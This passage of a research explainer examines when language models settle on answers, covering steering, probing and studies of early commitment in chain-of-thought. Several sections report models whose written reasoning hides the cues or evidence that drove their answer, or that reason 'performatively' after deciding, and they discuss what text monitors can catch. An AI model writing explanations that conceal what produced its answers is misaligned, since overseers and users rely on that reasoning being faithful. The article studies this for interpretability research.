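# When language models settle an answer, and why steering after the first answer token may not change it

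## How a model writes an answer and what steering changes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software then picks one piece, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer passage. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their replies this way, so the answer to a yes/no question appears at one place in the reply, with other words before or after it. Researchers who want to know what produced that answer can alter the network's internal numbers while it runs and check whether the answer changes. A common method is activation steering, which adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the internal state. Whether the vector can change the answer depends partly on when it is added, because the model computes things in a certain order.

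### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector and passes the vector through a stack of layers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) uses four small open models with between 26 and 36 layers each.

At every token position and every layer the model holds one vector, its activation there. A layer adds to the vector that arrives from the layer below and does not overwrite it. The vector at any height is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, give the step for layer ℓ essentially as follows, with some rescaling left out:

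h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a query from the current position and compares it with a key from that position and every earlier one. It turns the match scores into weights, then uses them to take a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values, from the same positions. Information therefore flows only forwards through the text.

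After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. For a yes/no question, the answer margin is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A margin of zero is a tie, and a margin of 2 gives "yes" about 88% of the two tokens' combined probability. The software may then take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, a small margin can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next.

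A language model uses the activations at each position to predict the next token. It therefore predicts the first token of a reply from the activations at the last position of the prompt, and the second token from the activations at the first.

### Prompt processing, decoding and the cache

Generation has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, usually many tokens in parallel. Each attention layer stores the keys and values it computes for these tokens in the key-value cache. In the second phase, decoding, the model processes one token at a time. It runs the newest token through all its layers, reads the cache through attention, adds the new token's keys and values to the cache, and outputs the next token.

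Prompt processing produces the first token of a reply, and decoding begins after that. *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on running several models efficiently, describes prompt processing as a function that takes the prompt and an empty cache and returns a filled cache and the first generated token. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, likewise start decoding after the first output token is selected. An intervention that is active only during decoding therefore cannot affect the computation that produces the first token.

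The cache saves the model from recomputing the keys and values of the entire text for every new token, but it takes up memory. Li and colleagues put this at roughly 320 KiB per token for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens. Standard decoding reads the stored entries without changing them, so a steering vector added at the tenth generated token changes nothing in the cache for the prompt or the first nine generated tokens.

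### The steering rule and the choices it leaves open

Steering replaces an activation h by a shifted one:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. The model's weights stay the same. The experimenter chooses v, α and the steering window, which is the set of layers and token positions where the vector is applied.

To build most steering vectors, an experimenter records activations on examples that show some behaviour and on examples that do not, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Akar summarises two well-known methods. Activation Addition uses a single pair of contrasting prompts and adds the difference at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the result at every position during generation. Neither method guarantees that the vector will affect the answer to a given question. For example, a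 vector built from cheerful and gloomy texts may well change the mood of an explanation without changing the margin between "yes" and "no".

The strength α has no natural unit. *Steering Awareness* (2025) builds each vector by subtracting the average activation for 152 neutral words from the activation for a concept. It does not rescale the result, so the same α is a larger push for some concepts than for others. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) rescales every steered activation to its original length. In one experiment, *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tried strengths from 0.01 to 10 and kept the most effective one that preserved at least 80% of the model's score on a general test. Some such limit is necessary because a strong enough push degrades everything the model does.

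Experimenters tend to steer at a middle layer or somewhat above it. *Right Token, Right Time* uses the sixteenth layer, and *Steering Awareness* uses a point about two-thirds of the way up. The layers above then process the shifted activation, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, so the effect on the next token depends on those layers as well as on v.

Steering methods differ most in which token positions they steer. *Steering Awareness* steers only the final prompt token. Akar explains that chat models wrap the user's text in a template whose extra tokens mark where the assistant's turn begins, so the final prompt token is usually one of these rather than a word the user typed. Representation finetuning, a related method that Wu (2025) describes in *On representation steering*, edits prompt tokens but not generated ones. *Right Token, Right Time* adds a gate m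 to the steering rule, h ← h + mαv, where m can differ from token to token.

Zhu and Zhu compared some of these windows on four models and five tasks. They steered the final prompt token alone, five tokens starting there, or the whole generation. The short windows often kept much of the effect of full steering and did less damage to general ability. On two tasks that prescribed the format of a mathematical answer, the effect appeared in the final answer after a stretch of reasoning, long after the steering had stopped. Early steering can persist in two ways. Later tokens draw on the altered keys and values in the cache, and any generated token that came out differently becomes part of the text that the model continues. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the two. The results show that brief early steering can have lasting effects, but because the tasks concerned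 safety, sentiment, politeness and format, they leave open whether it would turn a "yes" into a "no".

### Reading an activation and showing that the model uses it

Steering changes activations, while other tools read or swap them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the model's final answer, from activations. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

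Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another run or position, then lets the rest of the computation proceed. The researcher measures how much the output changes, for instance by the shift in the answer margin. If the margin shifts towards the answer of the run that supplied the activation, that activation influences the answer.

Barez and colleagues give several reasons why a successful probe does not establish this kind of influence. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also have picked up something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A powerful enough probe can even fit noise, so researchers train the same probe on random labels and compare the scores. A probe that predicts "yes" from the final prompt token therefore shows that the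 answer is readable there, but not that those activations produce the "yes".

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe detects, a researcher has to intervene by deleting the direction the probe found, steering along it, or patching it, and then see whether the model's behaviour changes. A consistent change is evidence that the model uses the information. A lack of change is harder to interpret because the model may hold the same information elsewhere and reach the same output by another path, as Barez and colleagues note for the deletion test.

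### Two meanings of "late"

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes information moving up through a model's layers at one position from information moving across positions through attention. In the literature, "late" can mean either a later layer or a later position.

"Late in the layers" means close to the output within a single pass. The logit lens converts the activation at an intermediate layer directly into token scores, as if the computation had stopped there. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, might enter the twenty highest-scoring tokens at layer 6 and reach first place only at the last layer, all before the model has output anything.

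"Late in the token sequence" means far along in the text, after many separate passes through the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* to distinguish their work from lens methods. They track the model's preference between two answers from token to token along a generated response.

Steering can be late in the layers but early in the sequence, or the reverse. In a 32-layer model, for example, a vector added at layer 30 of the final prompt token can still change the first generated token, though only two layers remain to process it. A vector added at layer 5 during the first decoding step cannot change that token, because it already exists. A change at one layer and position can affect only higher layers at that position and at later positions. When explaining answers, steering therefore counts as late if it begins only after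 the model has chosen the first answer token, whatever the layer.

### One question in three formats

The amount of text before the answer depends on the format of the reply. Suppose a user asks a model whether 14 + 7 + 22 + 5 is even. The sum is 48, so the correct answer is yes.

In the answer-first format, the reply is "Yes, because the sum is 48." The answer onset is the first token at which a reader or a parser (a program that extracts the answer) can tell what the answer is. Here it is the first generated token, "Yes", so all the computation behind it happens during prompt processing. The model generates the explanation during decoding, when "Yes" is already in the text, so writing out the explanation did not help choose the answer.

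The prompt can instead request reasoning before the answer. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct sums of this kind and required a five-line response whose last line reads "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". Here, processing the prompt yields only the first token of the working, and the answer onset is the "yes" or "no" after "Verdict:". The onset came on average 43 tokens into the response in their main condition, and the average ranged from 37 to 54 with other wordings and a different arithmetic task. Each of those earlier tokens adds its keys and values to the cache, and the pass that produces the "yes" or "no" can use all of them, so the working can contribute to the answer. However, the model's preference may also have stopped changing well before the onset, at a point researchers call commitment.

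The onset also depends on the reader. A program that looks for the word after "Verdict:" finds it only on the last line, but a person who reads "14 + 7 + 22 + 5 = 48" two lines earlier already knows what the verdict should be. The model could still write the wrong one.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work at length before they reply, move this text into a thinking section. Special markers open and close the section, and many products hide it or show only a summary. These models still process the prompt and then decode token by token, as described in *ThinKV* (2025), a paper on shrinking their cache. For the sum above, the model might add the numbers, check the total, close the thinking section and then write "Yes, because the sum is 48." A user who sees only the reply would place the answer onset at "Yes", but a researcher whose parser also covers the thinking section may place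 it much earlier, at a sentence such as "so the answer is yes". An experiment therefore has to state which text its parser reads.

A reasoning model's visible reply is word for word the same as in the answer-first format, but its first word may be the thousandth generated token. In the answer-first format, steering only the final prompt token acts directly on the answer. In a reasoning model, the same steering acts directly on the opening of the thinking section, and it can affect "Yes" only through the cache and everything the model writes in between. Steering that starts at the first decoding step is too late to change the answer in the answer-first format, but in a reasoning model it starts long before the answer.

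## The view that the answer is settled before it is written

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, its preference for "yes" might form as the reasoning proceeds, or it might reach its final value early, even though the text that follows still reads as undecided. Which of these happens is an open question, but many researchers now think the early pattern is common. Their modest claim is that the preference stabilises some way before the answer begins. A bolder claim is that it is already fixed when prompt processing ends, before the model has written any reasoning. The evidence for the modest claim is much stronger.

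Two papers from 2023 started this line of work. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues planted irrelevant cues in the prompt, for instance by reordering the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote explanations that defended it without mentioning the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut finished chains of thought short at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one it gave after the full reasoning. Where the two matched, the model could reach that answer without the remaining steps. The match rate varied widely between tasks, as it does in later measurements.

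### Measuring the preference at every token

Zhang and colleagues give the view its most exact form. Partway through a sum, the next token will be a digit or a label, so comparing "yes" with "no" as the next token is not very informative. They score a whole answer line instead. At each position they take the log-probability of continuing straight away with "Verdict: yes", do the same for "Verdict: no", and subtract:

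margin = log P("Verdict: yes" | text so far) − log P("Verdict: no" | text so far)

"Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no" may both be very unlikely continuations in the middle of the working, but the margin depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities. The probability of "Verdict:" is the same for both and cancels out, so the margin is the log-odds of "yes" over "no" if the model wrote the verdict line at that point. If an answer has several accepted phrasings, their probabilities are summed before the margin is calculated.

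The commitment time is the earliest position before the answer onset where the margin favours the model's eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and keeps the same sign from there until the onset. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the onset.

To see how the conditions interact, suppose that a model writes "yes" as its tenth token, with these invented margins after each of the nine tokens before it:

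| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −3.1 | −2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

The margin clears the threshold at token 4 but turns negative at token 5, so token 4 does not count. It is positive from token 6 onward, but at token 6 it is only 1.2, which is below the threshold. Token 7 meets every condition, so it is the commitment point. The margin dips to 1.7 at token 8, but after commitment it only has to stay positive. The lead is therefore 10 − 7 = 3 tokens.

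The main experiment used 352 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, all generated with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In three versions of the task, the model had to say whether a sum of four numbers is even, and in another, whether a + b is greater than c + d. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the experiment with templates tightened to make the answers easier to parse.

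| Version of the task | Responses | Mean onset (tokens) | Mean lead (tokens) | Mean lead in the stricter repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, standard wording | 96 | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Parity, new wording and line labels | 96 | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Parity, "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of two sums | 64 | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

Every parity response and 97% of the comparison responses had a commitment time. Raising the threshold from 2 to 8 still left mean leads of 14 to 21 tokens, and three other small models also showed positive leads. The finding that the preference stabilises before a parser can read the answer therefore seems reliable in these tasks.

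In the parity tasks, a minority of long leads pulls up the mean, and the median lead is only 9 or 10 tokens. The template also has the model write "parity = even" or "parity = odd" on the line before the verdict, which gives the answer away to a human reader. By a rough count, a lead of three or four tokens covers little more than the line break and "Verdict:", and ten tokens before the verdict the model has just finished writing the total. In a typical parity response, the answer may therefore be settled only once the working has produced the total.

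The comparison task is better evidence for early commitment, because the median lead among correct responses was 36 tokens, nearly the whole response. A plausible reason is that a rough estimate is often enough to tell which of two sums is larger, whereas the parity of a sum depends on every number in it.

The definition also needs the finished response, because nobody can check partway through whether the margin will change sign later. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple live rule that marks the answer as committed once the margin reaches 2 in absolute value and the last three available signs agree. On the parity tasks, it fired almost as soon as the response began and predicted the eventual answer 51 or 52% of the time, which is about chance, so large margins that early evidently carry almost no information about the verdict. In the stricter repeat, rules that they calibrated on other responses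 were right 90 to 100% of the time, but on the parity tasks those rules did not fire until at least 65% of the way through the response.

Committing to an answer early does not make it right. The model got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in 8 of those it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before writing it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a starker case, in which an open model gave an answer that violated the question's premise in 85 to 100% of runs, even with 4,096 tokens to think. Preliminary readings of its activations showed that answer before the model had written any. They also showed it in the rare runs that ended correctly, so the early reading did not always match the final answer.

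### A tautology and a confound

With greedy decoding, restarting a model from the middle of its response can't show when it committed to an answer. If someone restarts the model after 20 tokens, the text so far is the same, so the probabilities are the same and the model picks the same twenty-first token. The same holds for every later token. The model would therefore reach the same verdict even if nothing had favoured it until the last moment. The margin avoids this problem because it compares both answers at the midpoint instead of regenerating the text that leads to one of them.

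A more serious worry is that the margin might only reflect progress through the template. Margins tend to grow as the verdict approaches, and activations also encode which line the model is writing, so a probe that seems to measure the answer preference could be measuring position instead.

Zhang and colleagues address this by training a small network to compress each activation into two sets of eight numbers, one meant to capture the margin and the other the position, and testing how well each set predicts each quantity. On the standard parity task, the margin set predicted the margin with a correlation of 0.94, against 0.72 for the position set, and the position set was clearly better at predicting position. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the training labels. A correlation of 0.72 is still high, so the two kinds of information overlap heavily. As Zhang and colleagues claim,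 the result excludes only the simplest version of the worry, that the margin is nothing but position.

The same activations show that the direction encoding the preference varies across versions of the prompt. Linear probes trained and tested on the same version of the parity task recovered the margin with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96. When the probes were trained on the other versions and tested on the reworded prompt, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Anyone steering along an "answer direction" would therefore have to find it in the prompt format they mean to test.

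### Forcing an answer partway through the reasoning

The arithmetic responses are about 40 tokens long, while a reasoning model may write thousands. For reasoning models, most researchers use a version of Lanham and colleagues' test. They cut off the reasoning after a sentence, close the thinking section, begin an answer with words such as "the final answer is", and record what the model writes next. Repeating this after every sentence gives a sequence of forced answers.

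*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two questions that such a sequence can answer. The first is whether the model can already give the correct answer when forced to, and the second is whether the answer then stays correct at every later point. Only the second test measures commitment, because a forced answer can be right and then change.

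Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied this to several reasoning models and located the last change in each sequence. For Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These figures are averages over very different tasks. The table gives the share of Qwen3-4B's queries in which the forced answer never changed, starting from the answer forced before any reasoning. The smoothed figures count a new answer only once it has lasted for several sentences.

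| Task | Never changed, raw | Never changed, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% |

Choosing a tool requires little reasoning, and including it makes commitment appear earlier on average. In mathematics, the forced answer changed in about four out of five queries, with an average of seven changes per query before smoothing. When Datta and colleagues removed all the reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy also fell more in mathematics, by about 60 percentage points compared with about 15 on multiple-choice questions. The bold claim, that prompt processing fixes the answer, is therefore false for most of these mathematics problems. The modest claim is better supported, since even in mathematics 43% of the reasoning came after the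 last change.

Results were similar on harder tests, where between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change in the model's answer. One of these tests was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which the model scored 5.2%, so nearly all the answers it settled on there were wrong.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used the same cutting method to study how abruptly the answer forms. They ran three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B) on two sets of competition mathematics, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After each sentence they recorded the model's confidence in its forced answer, p(i), and the change from the sentence before:

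Δ(i) = p(i) − p(i−1)

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δ. In 3,119 mathematics traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. Confidence was mostly near either its level without reasoning or its final level. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. It came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning for gemma and after 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

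Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace in which the model already answered correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised the confidence by less than 0.5. Confidence therefore had to rise in the remaining traces, though not necessarily in one step. Because reasoning helped in these cases, they don't support the bold claim. They do show that even when the model needs to reason, it often has its final answer long before it stops reasoning. In many of the traces, it also held one or more other answers along the way, at an average probability of 0.69, and then dropped them.

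As a check, the researchers corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on a set of hard competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed the rest of the reasoning, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers only after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. At 50% corruption, the figures were 27% and 72%. The earlier text clearly matters more, but the later text matters too, since altering half of its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

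### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what a model's activations and its written words each reveal about its answer. They studied two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on questions with four options. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways.

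Boppana and colleagues forced an answer, as above, and also trained probes on the activations. Probes on a single token's activations did little better than chance, so they used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token and pool the activations over the text so far. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning and report which answer it had reached, if any. If the probes and forced answers identify the final answer well before this text monitor can, the model is writing as though undecided while its internal state already favours one option. They call such reasoning performative.

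The results depended on the type of question. On MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, and the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which needs several steps of inference, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

The researchers measured the contrast by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed during the reasoning. A value near 0 means the two rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's value was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the values were 0.435 and 0.227, so the difference between easy and hard questions was much less clear in that model.

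Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and became accurate only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large model answers from memory.

Some of the DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU nearly fit the bold claim. In 215 of 522, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. Backtracking, second thoughts and sudden realisations occurred less than half as often per step in these traces as in the others. Boppana and colleagues infer that such passages usually reflect real uncertainty. Scalena and colleagues are more sceptical, because they found plenty of hedging and rechecking after the boundary, where it made almost no difference to the forced answer.

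The model can still change its answer after the probe reaches high confidence. One question was what a short piece of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38, the model began reasoning about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

Scalena and colleagues also dispute the role of difficulty and conclude that the model family matters more. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Scalena and colleagues dropped the traces that were right without reasoning. This removed many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers.

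Forecasting also supports the bold claim. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to predict world events from news articles included in the prompt. When they forced a 32-billion-parameter forecaster to answer in a single pass, before any reasoning, its answer mostly matched the one it later gave. The forecasts are short free-text answers, so the model could not get a match by picking one of four letters. Sorting the questions by how widely these early answers spread let the researchers save 30 to 47% of the generated tokens with no loss of accuracy. The reasoning mainly sharpened the choice among candidates that were already likely, which fits a task where the evidence is already in the prompt and there is little to calculate. It also brought a small but real gain in accuracy, so it did change some of the answers.

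In the same paper, Sarfati and colleagues report a modern counterpart to the result of Turpin and colleagues. They removed news articles from the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter forecaster and checked whether its forecast and reasoning changed. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not reflect this. When they inserted fabricated evidence instead, the reasoning failed to reflect its influence only 2.9% of the time. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes also recovered the eventual answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

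### What the holders claim and what they disclaim

Of the researchers who report these results, Datta and colleagues go furthest, calling a large part of the reasoning redundant. In support, they report that when a probe decided when to stop, Qwen3-4B wrote about 500 fewer tokens per query and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. Boppana and colleagues say that performative reasoning depends on the model and the question.

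Zhang and colleagues make the most cautious claim, which is only that the model's preference between specified answer phrases stabilises before the answer is readable. They do not equate that preference with a belief. The result depends somewhat on the phrases chosen. When they scored the bare words "yes" and "no" instead of the full verdict line, the leading answer agreed at 89 to 100% of positions, depending on the version of the task. They also say they have not shown that the text after commitment is unfaithful or has no causal role. In their small steering pilot, the margin moved slightly but the generated answers stayed the same. Critics of the wider view add that a probe may only be detecting a word the model is about to write.

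Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words added in forced answering push the model to answer when it might otherwise have kept deliberating, so the method shows only what the model would answer if stopped at that point. They call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it doesn't change the final answer, but they warn against concluding that it is useless, since it might adjust the model's confidence or help with a follow-up question.

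Observing that an answer did not change after some point also does not show that it could not have changed. If a sequence of forced answers changes at all, it has a last change, and the answer stays the same after that by definition. Suppose a model solves a problem and then checks its work. If the check finds no mistake, the answer stays the same and the whole check counts as text written after commitment. If the check finds a mistake, the answer changes and the commitment time moves later. The measurement therefore counts successful corrections as reasoning that mattered and checks that find no mistake as reasoning that did not, although the model may have been doing the same thing in both cases. If the Python trace had been cut off at step 37, its answer would have looked settled.

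## The view that a readable answer is not yet a decision

Much of the evidence for early commitment comes from probes that recover the final answer partway through the reasoning. Sceptics accept that these probes are accurate but question what they detect. When a model reasons about a multiple-choice question, it usually names the options one after another. Just before it names an option, its activations must contain the information needed to do so. If that option is also its final answer, a probe trained on final answers can score well by detecting the next word.

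Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, test whether a model has decided on an answer once a probe can read it. In one setting, their probes recover the next option the model will name but almost nothing about its final answer. In another, the probes recover the final answer more easily than the next option. Han, Kim and Jeon therefore question what a successful probe proves, but they leave open that models may decide early.

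### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

A probe can score well by memorising its labelled training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, which assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

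A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the control task shows how much the second can memorise. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

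Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes mixed evidence on whether models use what probes find. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural subjects to adjust a model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences that test verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues deleted grammatical properties that probes could read accurately, but the model's predictions did not always get much worse.

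Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in their arithmetic tasks. They ranked attention heads by how well each head's output predicted the answer margin, and on the standard parity task the best correlation was 0.97. Steering the top-ranked heads moved the margin by an average of 0.03, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen heads, so the heads where the preference was easiest to read gave no better control over it.

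One remedy is to train the probe on labels that record a causal effect. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's written reasoning and patched each one into the last prompt position of a run that had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the patched run then answered correctly. Linear probes could predict this label, with an average score of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This does not fully resolve the next-word worry, because the patches were in late layers, where an activation that is about to produce the answer's name would presumably also lead the patched run to answer correctly.

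Their results also indicate that a linear probe can miss useful information in a model's activations. On a set of questions about causal judgement, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.52, close to chance. Yet when the researchers used the same activations and the known correct answers to build a steering direction for each question, the model's accuracy rose from 56% to 86%.

### Two probes at the same position

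Han and colleagues control for the next word by training a second probe to predict it. Their main task, DecisionDepth, is a synthetic puzzle in which the model picks one of several candidates, for example by following a chain of rules. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and in a random position, so the wording gives no hint of the answer. The model writes its reasoning as ordinary text and ends with an answer line. The researchers analysed only correct responses.

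Suppose that the answer to a puzzle is Heron and that the model begins its reasoning with "Checking Falcon first". (The names are invented.) The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the first wrong candidate that the model names before it has named the right one, here Falcon, and take the activation at the token just before the name.
2. Train one probe to predict the next candidate named (Falcon) from such activations, and another of the same design to predict the final answer (Heron).
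3. Test both on puzzles they have not seen, and compare each with its own chance level.

The probes are deliberately small, with 20,480 trainable parameters for Qwen3.5-4B. Each probe compresses the activation and every candidate's own activation, then picks the candidate whose compressed activation matches best.

The chance levels differ because the next candidate named is always a wrong one. With K candidates, a random guess finds the final answer with probability 1/K. A probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would find the next mention with probability 1/(K−1), so Han and colleagues use this higher figure for the next-mention probe. K varies between puzzles, so they average both. The emission gap is the amount by which the next-mention probe beats its chance level, minus the same amount for the final-answer probe:

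gap = [accuracy(next mention) − mean of 1/(K−1)] − [accuracy(final answer) − mean of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B, with accuracies written as fractions, this gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

which matches the published 0.696 up to rounding. For Llama-3.1-8B it gives

(0.867 − 0.244) − (0.240 − 0.192) = 0.623 − 0.048 = 0.575

| Model and task | Responses | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
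|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The accuracies are medians of three training runs, which is why the last row does not add up exactly. Logical Deduction is a public set of logic puzzles. Only 61 responses to these puzzles named a wrong candidate before the right one, so the Logical Deduction row also includes wrong candidates named afterwards and is weaker evidence.

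Accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers shuffled the next-mention labels during training or tested at a random position in the same response, so a simple artefact is unlikely. They also tested earlier layers, because the last layer has to predict the next token and might be a special case. At layer 16 of Qwen3.5-4B, neither the next mention nor the final answer was readable. At layers 20, 24 and 28, accuracy was at least 0.906 for the next mention, while for the final answer it stayed between 0.196 and 0.212.

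The final answer becomes readable mostly when the model is about to write it. Han and colleagues lined up the DecisionDepth responses at the point where the conclusion first names the answer. Sixteen tokens before that point, the probe's accuracy in identifying the answer was 0.182, which is chance. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. A researcher who measured only at the peak could easily conclude that the model had decided earlier, when it was preparing to write the name.

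The experiment cannot show how often this mistake has happened. Han and colleagues chose positions where the next word is never the final answer, and the final-answer probe scored close to chance, so the next word did not falsely raise its score. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether next-word signals explain the successful probes in other work. DecisionDepth also seems to require reasoning, since Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance when it had to answer without any. Defenders of early commitment would expect the answer to such puzzles to form late, as it did on the harder questions that Boppana and colleagues studied.

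### Whether the probe could have missed the answer

A score near chance might also come from a probe that is too weak. To test this, Han and colleagues planted the answer by adding the correct candidate's vector to each activation, then retrained the probe, and repeated this with smaller and smaller doses. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe recovered the answer with an accuracy of 0.975 at full dose, 0.317 at a tenth, 0.249 at a thirtieth and 0.221 with nothing planted. If the models represent the answer in the same way as the planted signal, the natural signal is weaker than a thirtieth of the full dose in Qwen3.5-4B and between a thirtieth and a tenth in Llama-3.1-8B.

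The condition matters because a model could represent its eventual answer along another direction, which this test would not cover. Even for the planted direction, the check gave little reassurance on Logical Deduction, where the probe missed a signal at a tenth of the dose.

There may also be a faint natural signal on DecisionDepth. In the main set of 353 responses, the final-answer probe was 0.035 above chance, or 1.7 standard errors. Han and colleagues had set a threshold of three standard errors in advance, so they do not count this as a detection. In a set of 883 responses, which includes positions after the model has named the right answer, the probe was 0.045 above chance and passed the threshold. The main set may contain a similar signal but have too few responses to confirm it.

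Han and colleagues also tried larger probes, with up to 6.3 million parameters, on activations from before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.300 to 0.959, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, around the chance level of 0.176. The larger probes were memorising the training puzzles, much as Hewitt and Liang would predict. They did not run this test at the positions just before a wrong candidate, so a larger probe might still find something there.

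### A setting where the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues then ran the comparison on the kind of question where other researchers had reported early answers, and the order reversed. They used Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test behind MMLU-Redux. They trained the probes on responses to MMLU-Redux questions and tested them on 467 other MMLU questions, under rules they had set before generating the data.

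Here the final answer is whatever the model chose, right or wrong. The next mention is the first option letter the model refers to in the following 64 tokens. The test covers every position in the thinking section where that letter differs from the final answer. The probe is an attention probe of the kind Boppana and colleagues used.

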